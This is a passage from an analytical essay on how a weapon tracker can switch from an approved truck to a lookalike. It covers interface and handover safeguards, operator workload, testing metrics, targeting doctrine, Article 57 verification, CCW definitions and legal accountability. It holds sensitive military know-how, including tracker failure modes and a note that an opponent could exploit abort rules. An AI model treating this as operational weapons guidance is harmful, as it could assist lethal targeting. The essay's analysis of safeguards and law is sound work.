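The method also handles information that arrives late. In Farrell's example, a sensor takes an image at minute 70, but the image reaches the system at minute 150, after tracks A and B became ambiguous at minute 140. The system attaches the image to track A as it was at minute 70, then works forward and mixes the identities at minute 140. A simpler system might attach the image to whatever track A follows now, which could be the other vehicle.

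#### Adapting the method to one approved truck

Farrell's method estimates what type of object each track represents, so it would need a change to protect the approval of an individual truck. Suppose each track has a 90% chance of being a pickup before the two become ambiguous. The same calculation gives 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 90% afterwards, because swapping two pickups doesn't change what either one is. The system would have to include "the truck the commander approved" as a possible identity, and its probability would then fall after the bridge.

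With this change, the method would give each truck a 50% chance of being the approved one, instead of the earlier 71% and 29%, because it ignores which pairing fits the movement better. This is cautious if the tracker's motion model may be wrong, but the 71% could still help an operator decide which truck to examine first.

Farrell's method could also reveal a switch the tracker missed, because it keeps the conflict between two pieces of evidence as a separate figure. Many methods hide that conflict by rescaling the remaining probabilities. Suppose a track is 90% likely to be the approved truck, and a new image makes it 90% likely to be a different one. Rescaling would give 50% for each, as if there were too little evidence. Farrell's method would also show a conflict of 0.82, which suggests that the old and new evidence may come from different trucks.

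### From a doubtful track to a new decision

After the bridge, the tracker should keep both pairings and show them to the operator. It could replace the solid marker with dashed markers around both trucks, labelled 71% and 29%. Multiple-hypothesis trackers already calculate rival pairings but usually display only the best one. Puscas warns that features meant to explain an AI system can make the interface more complex and weaken human control. The display should therefore show rival pairings only when they are close and involve an approved object.

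The probability has to be passed on with the authorization when another operator, sensor or weapon takes over. If a track that is 71% likely to be the right object goes through a handover with a 95% chance of matching it correctly, the probability falls to about 67%, assuming the two errors are independent. A new operator who saw only a fresh, steady track would have no reason to doubt it. The new watch on the Gettysburg was in a similar position when it took over without knowing about the IFF faults.

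The system should suspend the authorization when the confidence falls below a limit the commander set beforehand. The sensors can keep following both trucks, but the weapon must not attack either. A probability limit isn't enough by itself, because a tracker can assign a high probability to the wrong vehicle. The system should therefore also suspend the authorization after events such as a handover or an occlusion that lasts longer than a set time or hides a similar vehicle nearby.

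To lift the suspension, someone has to compare the truck with the one the commander approved. The system could show a stored image of the approved truck beside current images of both candidates, without indicating which one the tracker rated the better match. The answer options should include "neither" and "cannot tell". Showing only "Confirm target?" beside the marked truck would not prompt this comparison.

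If the operator doesn't answer or can't tell whether the system is still tracking the same target, the authorization should stay suspended. A weapon already in flight should break off the attack while it still can.

The benefit depends on how well the operator can tell the trucks apart. Suppose the tracker follows the more likely truck in 100 situations like the one at the bridge. The operator judges independently of the tracker whether the followed truck is the approved one, and the weapon attacks only if the operator says yes.

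| Rule after the bridge | Approved truck hit | Other truck hit | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without asking | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Ask an operator who is right 90% of the time | 64 | 3 | 33 |
| Ask an operator who is right 55% of the time | 39 | 13 | 48 |
| Abort whenever the track is doubtful | 0 | 0 | 100 |

An operator who is right 90% of the time prevents 26 of the 29 wrong strikes but also stops seven correct ones. At 55%, the operator prevents only 16 wrong strikes and stops 32 correct ones, and a quarter of the remaining strikes still hit the wrong truck. When two clean pickups are the same model, a second look may be little better than a guess, so the operator needs a number plate, a view of the driver or continuous video from another sensor.

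### What the questions cost

Suppose an operator supervises eight tracks and the system asks about each one every four minutes. The operator then gets two questions a minute. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the operator spends 40 seconds of every minute answering, which leaves 20 seconds for everything else.

The questions will sometimes overlap. If they arrive at random and the operator answers them in order, the average wait grows quickly with the number of tracks.

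| Tracks | Time spent answering per minute | Average wait before the operator starts on a question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 12 | 60 seconds | Keeps growing |

With eight tracks, an answer takes 40 seconds on average, including the wait, and a truck at 15 m/s covers 600 m in that time. Real delays could be longer, because several vehicles may reach the same busy junction together. The system could reduce the operator's workload by asking only about objects with an active strike authorization. If only two of the eight tracks had one, answering would take the operator ten seconds of every minute. The other tracks could display a warning until someone needed to rely on them.

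#### Alarm fatigue

Frequent questions can also make operators careless. Eight tracks would produce 120 questions an hour. If the tracker had switched trucks in 5% of those cases, an operator who always approved the marked truck would be right 114 times and miss all six switches.

Raising the threshold for asking a question would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more switches. The system could also ask test questions with known answers, as long as no weapon can act on them. A supervisor could then see whether the operator was still comparing the trucks or had started to approve everything. These tests would add to the operator's workload, so they would have to be rare.

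#### Lost links and missed targets

A weapon that has lost its link can't send the operator a query. Even with a perfect link and no queue, a 20-second answer would come too late for the drone in the earlier example, which covered its last 500 m in 18 seconds. The operator therefore has to re-confirm the target before the last 500 m, and the weapon needs instructions for any doubt that arises later. If the default is to abort, the drone must also have somewhere safe to go. Near the end of a dive, it may be unable to turn away without hitting something else.

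If the weapon aborts and the escaped truck goes on to fire rockets, people may be killed or injured. An opponent who knows the rule could also drive similar trucks under bridges to make weapons abort. A commander may therefore accept more doubt when an attack is imminent than when the truck can be followed until tomorrow. The commander should make that choice when setting the limit, before an operator has to answer under pressure.

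### Measuring whether the right object was engaged

An operator can answer every question and still approve the wrong truck, so counting confirmations doesn't show whether the safeguards work. CNA argues for focusing on the outcome, specifically on reducing inadvertent engagements, instead of on process considerations such as human control. For identity switches, a suitable measure would be

match rate = engagements in which the authorized object was the one engaged / all engagements

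In the bridge table, the match rate is 71% without a question, 96% with the better operator and 75% with the worse one. A strike on another truck counts as an error even if that truck also turns out to be a military target. A strike on the approved truck counts as a match even if the original intelligence about it was wrong, because that mistake is counted separately as a misclassification.

A system could achieve a high match rate by almost never attacking, so testers should also report how often it aborted an attack on the right object. They should give separate results for open roads, occlusions beside lookalikes, handovers and lost links, because a good average could come mostly from easy cases.

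The same trials could provide the comparison that Trabucco and Heller found missing. Testers could give identical scenarios to people working alone, to an automatic system and to people using that system, then compare their match rates and missed targets. The comparison would need simulated attacks on vehicles whose identities the testers know throughout.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of engagements hit the wrong object, testers would need to run 299 independent engagements without an error. They would need that many for each condition in which they wanted to make the claim, so 299 successes on empty roads would not establish the error rate at a bridge with two similar trucks.

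## What doctrine and the law of war require before the strike

Military doctrine and the law of war both require attackers to check the object they are about to strike, not just the entry on an approved target list. If the tracker switches from one pickup to another, nobody has made that check on the second truck. But the law requires only feasible checks, so a crew with no practical way to detect the switch may not have broken the law. Lawyers disagree about whether people must complete the legal assessment before activating an autonomous weapon or whether part of it continues afterwards.

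### From a target list to an object on the ground

NATO plans attacks in a cycle of six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, explains that target selection starts before anyone has a particular object in view. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves broad sets of targets. In the first phase, the commander turns political aims into military tasks. Staff then research possible targets and work out which weapon or other means would suit each one. The remaining phases cover the commander's decision, the attack and an assessment of its results.

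Sari describes how a target moves through this cycle under the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine. Analysts put it on a candidate list and collect intelligence about it in a folder. Staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date, then validate the target, which means deciding whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. If it passes, the commander can add it to a prioritized list, which serves as an order to attack.

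Up to this point, everyone has assessed the target as the folder describes it, possibly weeks before the attack. The crew connect that description to a physical object through positive identification. NATO defines this as a recognition, based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics, that gives reasonable certainty that a "functionally and geospatially defined entity" is a valid military objective. The crew therefore need to establish what the object does and where it is, and both facts have to be about the same object. At Kunduz, the crew had coordinates for an intelligence headquarters and a description that they matched to a hospital. In the bridge example, the crew know what the first truck was used for and where the second truck is.

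Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing". The warning is about forgetting a campaign's purpose, but a crew working through an approved list could also lose track of whether the object in front of them is the one on the list.

#### When tracking takes the place of a final check

The approved truck would probably not go through the full cycle, because a truck that has just collected rockets may be gone within the hour. For such targets, NATO uses a faster process called dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A drone finds the truck, and its crew fix its position and identify it. They track it while a commander checks the rules of engagement, estimates the harm to civilians and approves the strike. After the attack, they collect information about the result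 and assess it.

In planned attacks, positive identification is a separate step just before the weapon is used. Sari explains that in dynamic targeting, the crew establishes it early and maintains it by tracking the target until the attack. This saves time and works well while the truck stays in plain view. But if the tracker switches trucks under the bridge, it carries the first truck's identification over to the second. A crew that treats an unbroken track as continued identification has a reason to skip the check that would reveal the error. Suspending the authorization after a long occlusion would restore that check.

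Positive identification also does not ensure compliance with the law. Sari cites a warning from Ekelhof's later work that a crew may formally obtain positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. For instance, a crew could match a phone signal to a truck without learning whether the truck has any military use.

### What Article 57 requires

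The main legal rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. The rule requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the protocol does not prohibit attacking it. The duty is also customary law, so it binds states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

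The duty falls on anyone who has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. Sari cites the British manual, under which responsibility ranges from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. A drone operator who can hold fire after the bridge would therefore have to take part in verifying the target, even if a general approved the strike.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may consider the danger to troops who would have to move closer, or the need for a reconnaissance aircraft elsewhere. The governments that drafted the protocol rejected wording under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives, because they considered an absolute duty unrealistic. Hitting the wrong truck therefore does not by itself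 prove that the attackers broke the rule.

#### The duty to stop

Article 57 also covers what happens after the decision to attack. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), attackers must do what they feasibly can to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that they are not aiming at a military objective. The same applies once it is clear that the attack would probably harm civilians out of proportion to its military advantage. Attackers cannot rely only on instructions given in advance and must also keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

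The duty to stop offers little protection against an unnoticed identity switch, because the crew have seen no sign of a problem. But if the display shows that the match is only 71% likely to be right, the crew know they may be aiming at a truck nobody has examined. They then have to resume verification, even though nothing yet shows that the second truck is civilian.

A crew with a less informative display may therefore find it easier to argue that they did everything feasible, but this does not necessarily excuse the planners who chose the equipment. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. The same reasoning could apply to a tracker. If planners know that their tracker often confuses vehicles at bridges, they could order a second look, keep another drone overhead or choose a weapon that lets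 the operator confirm the target while the weapon is in flight.

The switch can also invalidate the estimate of civilian harm. Sari points out that nobody can make that estimate without knowing the actual target's nature, location and surroundings. Suppose the commander approved the strike because the first truck carried only two fighters and was leaving the town. If the second truck has a family in the back or is driving beside a bus, the estimate was correct for the first truck but does not apply to the second.

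### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari divides the verification required by Article 57 into four parts. Attackers must gather information about the target, assess the reliability of that information and decide whether the target can lawfully be attacked. The fourth part, individuation, means confirming that the object they are about to strike is the one they verified.

| Part of the duty | Approved truck | Truck under the marker after the switch |
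|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Hours of video and a report linking it to a rocket crew | Only what the camera has shown since the bridge |
| Assessing reliability | Analysts compared the video with the report | Nobody has assessed anything about this truck |
| Legal characterization | The commander judged it a military objective | Nobody has made this judgment |
| Individuation | The operator confirmed it before the bridge | The tracker gave it the old number |

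As the table shows, reviewing the folder again would not help, because the first three parts were sound but the conclusions were about another vehicle.

Sari bases the fourth part on the wording of Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and on a 1958 draft that required attackers to have "duly identified" them. The US law of war manual also requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target. Appeals judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. They refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the general character of the areas attacked, and looked at who had been targeted in each incident. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or a lorry.

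Sari concludes that the duty lasts until the attackers have identified the actual object, and that they must keep their information current until the attack. A weapon that finds its own targets does part of this work after launch.

#### What the machine has to keep matched

The machine's share of the targeting work depends on the weapon. With the radar-hunting Harpy, people decide before launch which signatures belong to lawful targets. Sari considers the machine's share small because the Harpy recognizes a target by the same signature that puts it in the approved category, and attacks as soon as it confirms the match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically aborts the attack.

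Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon based on the SPICE-250 bomb, which searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle. The weapon recognizes them by learned visual features that are only proxies for what makes them lawful targets. If it finds more than one, it ranks them and tracks the one it chooses until impact. Sari writes that this tracking keeps the individuation of the target up to date.

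That is true only if the tracking works. The hypothetical bomb could select a self-propelled gun, lose it behind a building and then track a lorry that looks similar from above. The legal duty would extend until impact, but the machine would have failed to carry out the last part of it. A final check against the approved target type would catch a lorry that looked different enough, but not a switch from one pickup to another.

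Sari treats weapons launched at one preselected target separately and expects the operator to verify that target before launch. But the argument for individuation also applies to these weapons. An operator can correctly identify the approved truck before firing a missile but cannot confirm in advance which truck the seeker will find two minutes later. If verification requires confirming the object that the weapon will hit, the operator can be left with part of that duty unfinished at launch when the target is moving, even when a person chose the target.

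### The ICRC's assessment at activation

The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after someone activates it, so it requires users to make the legal assessment at activation. They must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make while active would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it occurs. They must also allow for foreseeable changes, errors and malfunctions, and for an enemy's attempts to deceive the weapon.

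Few places are predictable enough for such an assessment, so the ICRC wants strict limits on where these weapons operate, for how long and against which targets. It would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the bridge problem, a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

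The ICRC's analysis does not cover every weapon that could switch targets. The ICRC does not count a system as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a predefined target. The paper's rules for autonomous weapons would therefore cover a drone sent to find and attack pickups of a certain type, but not a missile launched at one approved pickup, although Article 57 would still apply to the missile strike.

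#### The dispute over who makes the final match

Sari objects that users cannot classify a specific object at activation if the weapon has not found one yet. If only people may make the legal assessments, and one of those assessments must concern the specific object, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari therefore argues that machines may carry out parts of verification if they meet the standard the law sets for people. Where people can feasibly verify with greater confidence, other things being equal, they must take part.

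The objection is weaker where every possible target is lawful. A commander who knows that all the emitters in a valley are enemy radars knows that whichever one the weapon selects is an enemy radar. Something still has to establish that the signal comes from one of those emitters. The ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks, and comparing a signal with a library looks like one. Sari replies that gathering and matching information are parts of verification, so the line between technical and legal tasks is unclear. In such a valley, the disagreement changes little about what the commander has to do.

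It also makes little difference to the bridge problem. Whether this is the same truck as before is a question of fact. On either view, software could help answer it, and people would remain responsible for relying on the answer.

#### Applying both views to an unnoticed switch

The two views differ more in when they prompt someone to look for problems. The ICRC's rule is meant for autonomous weapons, but planners could apply the same test to a missile aimed at one truck by asking before launch which other vehicles it might hit. In the acquisition-basket example, the seeker would find at least one other vehicle about two times out of three. Planners could not be satisfied that every possible strike was lawful, so they would have to wait or use another weapon. Checking before launch protects people even if the weapon later loses its link.

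An assessment made before launch cannot establish which truck has just come out from under a bridge. Sari's account extends verification to that later moment, but this is difficult in practice. If the link is down, software on the weapon has to do the check, and it may be the same software that confused the trucks. The weapon would need an independent way to compare the truck ahead with the approved one, or it would have to break off the attack.

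An armed force can combine the two approaches. The ICRC itself wants users of autonomous weapons to be able to monitor them and intervene in time, and wants the weapons to destroy or neutralize themselves if they don't allow this. Faster targeting makes intervention harder. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

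### Targets lost from sight and records out of date

Some national manuals are more specific than Article 57. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires attackers to re-identify a person if they lose sight of that person or otherwise doubt where the person is. In a planned operation, they have to locate "the right person". Of the rules Sari describes, the re-identification rule fits an identity switch best, because it applies as soon as the target disappears, even if nobody has noticed an error.

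The rule covers people, but its reasoning applies equally to vehicles. An operator can lose track of which truck is the target when it passes under a bridge, just as they can lose track of a person in a crowd. If Norway extended the rule to vehicles, the crew in the bridge example would have to identify the truck again before firing, even with the marker back in place.

Such a rule would still need to specify how long an interruption must last before it requires re-identification, since a tree can hide a truck for a fraction of a second. It would also need to say whether an automatic match counts as re-identification. If it did, the tracker could satisfy the rule by repeating its own mistake. Requiring evidence the tracker had not already used, such as a number plate or another drone's unbroken video, would avoid this.

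Under Denmark's manual, putting a person or object on an approved target list does not complete verification. Attackers must have sufficiently current intelligence and keep reassessing the target until the attack. The manual also calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. Britain similarly requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

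The school strike in Minab shows what such rules are meant to prevent. The missile hit the recorded location, but the record did not reflect a change at the site, so the error did not require a tracker to switch from one object to another. Satellite images had shown the change years earlier, so comparing the record with a recent image appears to have been feasible.

Current intelligence might not have helped at the bridge. The video of the approved truck could be only a minute old, but after the switch the system is tracking a different truck. Re-identification might not have saved the school, because a crew could have confirmed that it was the building in the file without discovering that the file was wrong. Attackers therefore need to check both that they have the right object and that what they know about it is still true.

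### How certain attackers have to be

Neither Article 57 nor the expert manuals set a minimum probability. States describe the required certainty in different words, which Sari compares. The table applies these standards to the moment after the bridge, when the marked truck has a 71% chance of being the approved one. The last column assumes that the evidence against the approved truck was conclusive. It shows how the standards might apply and is not settled law, since none of them was written for track probabilities.

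| Source | Standard | Possible result for a 71% match |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful | Met |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" | Arguably met |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" | Probably not met, since the risk of error is nearly one in three |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably not met |
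| ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol | More information needed even if doubt is slight | Not met |

The same match could thus justify a strike under one country's standard but not another's. The result could also differ within one country. A match at 71% would meet Norway's general standard, but the crew would still have to look again if Norway's re-identification rule applied. Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic because attackers rarely have complete information.

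In practice, the evidence against the approved truck would not be conclusive either. Suppose the commander was 90% sure that it was a military objective, and there is a 2% chance that the other truck is one. After the bridge, the chance that the marked truck is a military objective is

0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.02 ≈ 64%

If the commander had been only 70% sure, the result would be about 50%. Evidence that clearly met a more-likely-than-not standard before the bridge would barely meet it afterwards, even though no one had learned anything new about the approved truck.

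Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, in cases of doubt, to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian, a rule that would cover most pickups. Sari argues that a machine can apply this presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That requires software that keeps and uses the 29% assigned to the rival pairing. If the tracker discards that pairing, it keeps no record of the doubt, and the attack would continue.

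Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A commander might accept more doubt if the rocket crew is about to fire on a town than if the truck is driving home empty. But the commander first has to consider whether it is possible to find out more. If a drone can follow both trucks for two minutes until their number plates come into view, and nothing urgent prevents it, Article 57 requires the commander to wait, even if 71% would otherwise be enough.

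### Autonomous weapon or malfunction

A switch also raises the question of whether the weapon that fired counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The 5 June 2026 draft from the UN talks describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon can still meet this definition if people set the category of target in advance, but not if the personnel involved determine the specific target or group of targets.

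Negotiators added this exclusion in March 2026, at first for cases in which the personnel "chooses" the target. According to Sari, some delegations had feared that the definition would cover existing homing missiles and fire-and-forget weapons. Others feared loopholes, since a weapon might fall outside the definition merely because a person approves whatever the machine proposes.

If a missile launched at the approved truck hits its lookalike after a single unexpected identity switch, the switch is better described as a malfunction, and it would also count as one under the US directive. Similarly, a bomb with a broken fin does not become autonomous when it lands on the wrong house. Read literally, the exclusion would no longer apply to the missile, because nobody determined that it should engage the second truck. But the weapon's legal category would then depend on what it hit, and lawyers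 have to review weapons before anyone uses them.

This is less convincing if choosing between lookalikes is a normal part of how the weapon works. A seeker that locks on after launch may find three pickups, compare each with a stored image and attack the best match. Sari describes selection as choosing between alternatives according to criteria, which is what the seeker does. Sari still excludes weapons aimed at one preselected target from the definition, because their task is to find that target, not choose a new one. But Sari accepts that the weapon moves closer to autonomous target selection if operators widen the search so that the seeker may attack any vehicle of a certain type.

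The United States has told the UN talks that operators generally fire such weapons when they expect them to lock on to the intended target. That expectation has little basis if the search area contains several similar pickups that the seeker cannot tell apart. In the earlier example with a 300 m radius, a random choice would hit the approved truck only 60% of the time. Software and chance would then largely determine whether the weapon hit the truck the operator chose.

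A workable test would look at how the weapon performs in the conditions where a force intends to use it. If it nearly always stays on the object a person chose, an occasional switch is a malfunction. If it often has to choose between plausible candidates, reviewers should treat that choice as target selection, whatever the operator intended. States would have to set the threshold between the two.

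Negotiators have discussed this step but haven't settled how to treat it. In a 2025 background paper, the chair of the talks distinguished several meanings of "identification". The narrowest was recognizing an object as the intended target, as a tracker has to do after the bridge. Most homing missiles would be autonomous if this alone counted as selecting a target, but if it didn't count, a weapon could fall outside the definition even though its software performs the step badly.

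Article 57 applies whether or not a weapon meets the definition, but the draft's additional safeguards cover only weapons that do. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes these safeguards as they stood in a July draft report. They include tests in realistic and varied environments, and identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. The draft also requires traceability, which could help investigators reconstruct an identity switch. A missile that often switched between similar trucks could fall outside these requirements because a person had picked one truck before launch. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring that any weapon that follows a chosen object be tested to see whether it stays on that object.

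### The November 2026 review conference

The ICRC urged states to preserve the July draft and use it as the basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. It also wanted to restore a provision from earlier versions that would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its example was a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a strike. The limit would bar autonomous weapons from striking most buses and pickups. It would not affect a missile that the definition excludes because an operator chose its target.

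The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, met in Geneva in November for their review conference. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), this was because the United States and Russia opposed one.

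Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference ended on 21 November after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. A later meeting could adopt the result as a binding protocol, but a single state could prevent this because decisions require consensus. For now, a crew's duty to look again after the bridge depends on existing law, their country's manual and their orders.

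## Who answers when the wrong object is struck

An operator who approves the right truck and never learns that the tracker switched to another has almost certainly not committed a war crime, even if everyone in the second truck was a civilian. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who knew that a switch was likely and went ahead anyway. The state may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty, but only if its forces broke a rule, and lawyers disagree on whether a reasonable mistake counts as a violation.

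### When a mistake excuses

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the circumstances, such as taking an ambulance for a tank. In criminal law, it excuses a person who, because of the mistake, lacked the state of mind that the crime requires. Hathaway and Khan (2024) explain in *“Mistakes” in War* that international courts differ on which state of mind is required for the crime of attacking civilians.

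| State of mind | Example at the bridge | Enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal? | Enough for the International Criminal Court (ICC)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: wanting the result | The operator wants to kill the family in the second truck | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge: being practically certain of it | The operator sees that the marker is on the family's truck and fires | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness: consciously ignoring a serious, unjustified risk | The operator sees a 29% risk of error and fires without any urgent reason | Yes | No |
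| Negligence: missing a risk that one should have noticed | The operator has forgotten a training warning about lookalikes | No | No, except for some commanders |

Heller argues that an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, rules out a war crime. A reply in the discussion of Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) adds that a mistake has to be reasonable only if the crime requires no more than negligence. But according to Hathaway and Khan, the law professor Marko Milanovic holds that a mistake is excused only if it is both honest and reasonable. An unreasonable mistake means that the attackers did not take feasible precautions.

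These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Heller asks whether a person committed a crime, while Milanovic asks whether the attack broke the law of war. An attack can break the law of war without anyone being guilty of a crime.

The main dispute is whether recklessness is enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime. Hathaway and Khan argue that the ICC has a stricter standard because it handles only the gravest crimes, and that reckless attacks on civilians remain war crimes under customary law. Other scholars apply the ICC's standard in other courts too. The law professor Jens Ohlin worries that treating recklessness as intent would criminalize lawful attacks in which commanders foresee some civilian deaths. He would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan consider such foreseen deaths a separate issue.

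An honest belief doesn't necessarily rule out recklessness. An operator can believe the marker is probably on the right truck while knowing there is a 29% chance it isn't.

Ordinary murder law can be stricter about such mistakes. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile had shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that the crew still intended to shoot down the aircraft and kill those aboard. The convicted men lacked the immunity from murder charges that soldiers in a war between states normally have for lawful acts of war. A drone crew without that immunity might also be unable to rely on its mistake if it hit the wrong truck.

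### The operator who never saw the switch

In the bridge example, the operator's only mistake was believing the marker was still on the approved truck. If the display showed a steady marker and no warning, the operator was unaware of any specific risk and was at most negligent. Whether the mistake was reasonable depends, for instance, on whether the operator had time to look for a number plate and whether orders required a new check after an occlusion.

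But if the display showed 71% and 29%, an operator who could have waited two minutes for a clear view of both plates, and fired anyway, may have been reckless. Prosecutors might still not bring charges. In 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge in Serbia and hit a train that the pilot hadn't known was about to cross. The bridge was still standing, so the pilot fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. Hathaway and Khan report that a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor was divided over whether the second attack was reckless, but agreed that the incident should not be investigated.

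### The commander who accepted a known switch rate

A commander can be personally guilty for giving an order. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges ruled that the person giving the order must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that carrying it out would involve a crime.

Suppose tests show that 1% of engagements hit the wrong object, and a commander approves 300 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is

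1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Although the risk of a wrong strike in each engagement is only 1%, the commander can be almost sure that the campaign will include one. Hathaway and Khan point out that courts and investigators judge incidents one at a time, which leaves them no good way to deal with errors that a system produces repeatedly. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that states have not agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful.

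A low average error rate is a weak defence for a commander who knows where the errors happen. If the rate is 1% overall but 29% after a target passes under a bridge among lookalikes, a commander who allows strikes there without a fresh check is knowingly accepting the higher risk.

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. For military commanders, the ICC's statute requires only that they should have known of the crimes, which is close to negligence. But Heller points out that a subordinate must have committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake and nobody else was at fault, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

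Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too. They also propose holding people responsible as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no fault.

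According to Heller, nearly all scholars deny that a machine can be a subordinate in this sense. One difficulty is that a tracker has no intentions, so an identity switch can't be a crime that requires them. If courts dropped the intent requirement for machines, a commander could be convicted for negligently failing to prevent a tracker's error, but not for failing to prevent the same honest error by a soldier. The accessory proposal fits the problem better because it makes liability depend on what the person knew.

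### The developer who did not measure it

Heller describes a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The programmer knows about the flaw, but the officer who activates the weapon doesn't. Heller argues that the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting a war crime. By the same reasoning, a tester who hid results showing that a tracker often confused similar trucks could be guilty even if the operator was not. But aiding usually requires someone else to have committed the crime, and in Heller's example the officer has not.

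A developer who never measured the switch rate is harder to prosecute, because failing to measure it is usually negligence unless the developer suspected a serious problem and chose not to look. The criminal law therefore gives developers a reason not to find out how often their tracker fails. A military buyer can counter this by refusing any tracker without a measured rate.

### What the state owes

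State responsibility doesn't require a guilty individual. It requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations (Pacholska, 2022, *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*). Soldiers' conduct on duty is attributable to their state, even if they disobey orders. If the crew or its planners skipped a feasible check after the bridge, the state is responsible whatever the operator believed.

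If they did everything feasible, the answer is less clear. Some scholars think any direct attack on civilians breaks the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break it. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for evidence that Eritrea meant to target civilians, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. On this view, the families of the people in the second truck might have no legal claim.

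A state might also call the switch a technical failure. Pacholska notes that a mechanical malfunction usually excuses the state, but an overlooked design failure can make it responsible under its duty to review new weapons. An identity switch is closer to a design failure, because it can happen when the tracker works as its designers intended.

A responsible state must make full reparation, which includes compensation and an acknowledgment of the wrong. The reform section of *“Mistakes” in War*, which Hathaway wrote without Khan, argues for emphasizing the state's duty to correct systems that keep producing errors, because punishing more individuals would do little to reduce the errors those systems cause. For a tracker, that could mean fixing the software or no longer using it near objects that resemble the target.

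### The dispute over an accountability gap

Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should then be criminally liable. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* accepts that existing law still applies but notes that it can be hard to trace who programmed, activated or authorized an attack.

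Heller replies that the same responsibility gap exists when soldiers make honest mistakes, so it counts against autonomous weapons only if these weapons make it larger. Having many people involved may narrow the gap, because one of them may have known about the flaw. SIPRI (2022), a Swedish peace research institute, describes state and individual responsibility as complementary ways to prevent a gap.

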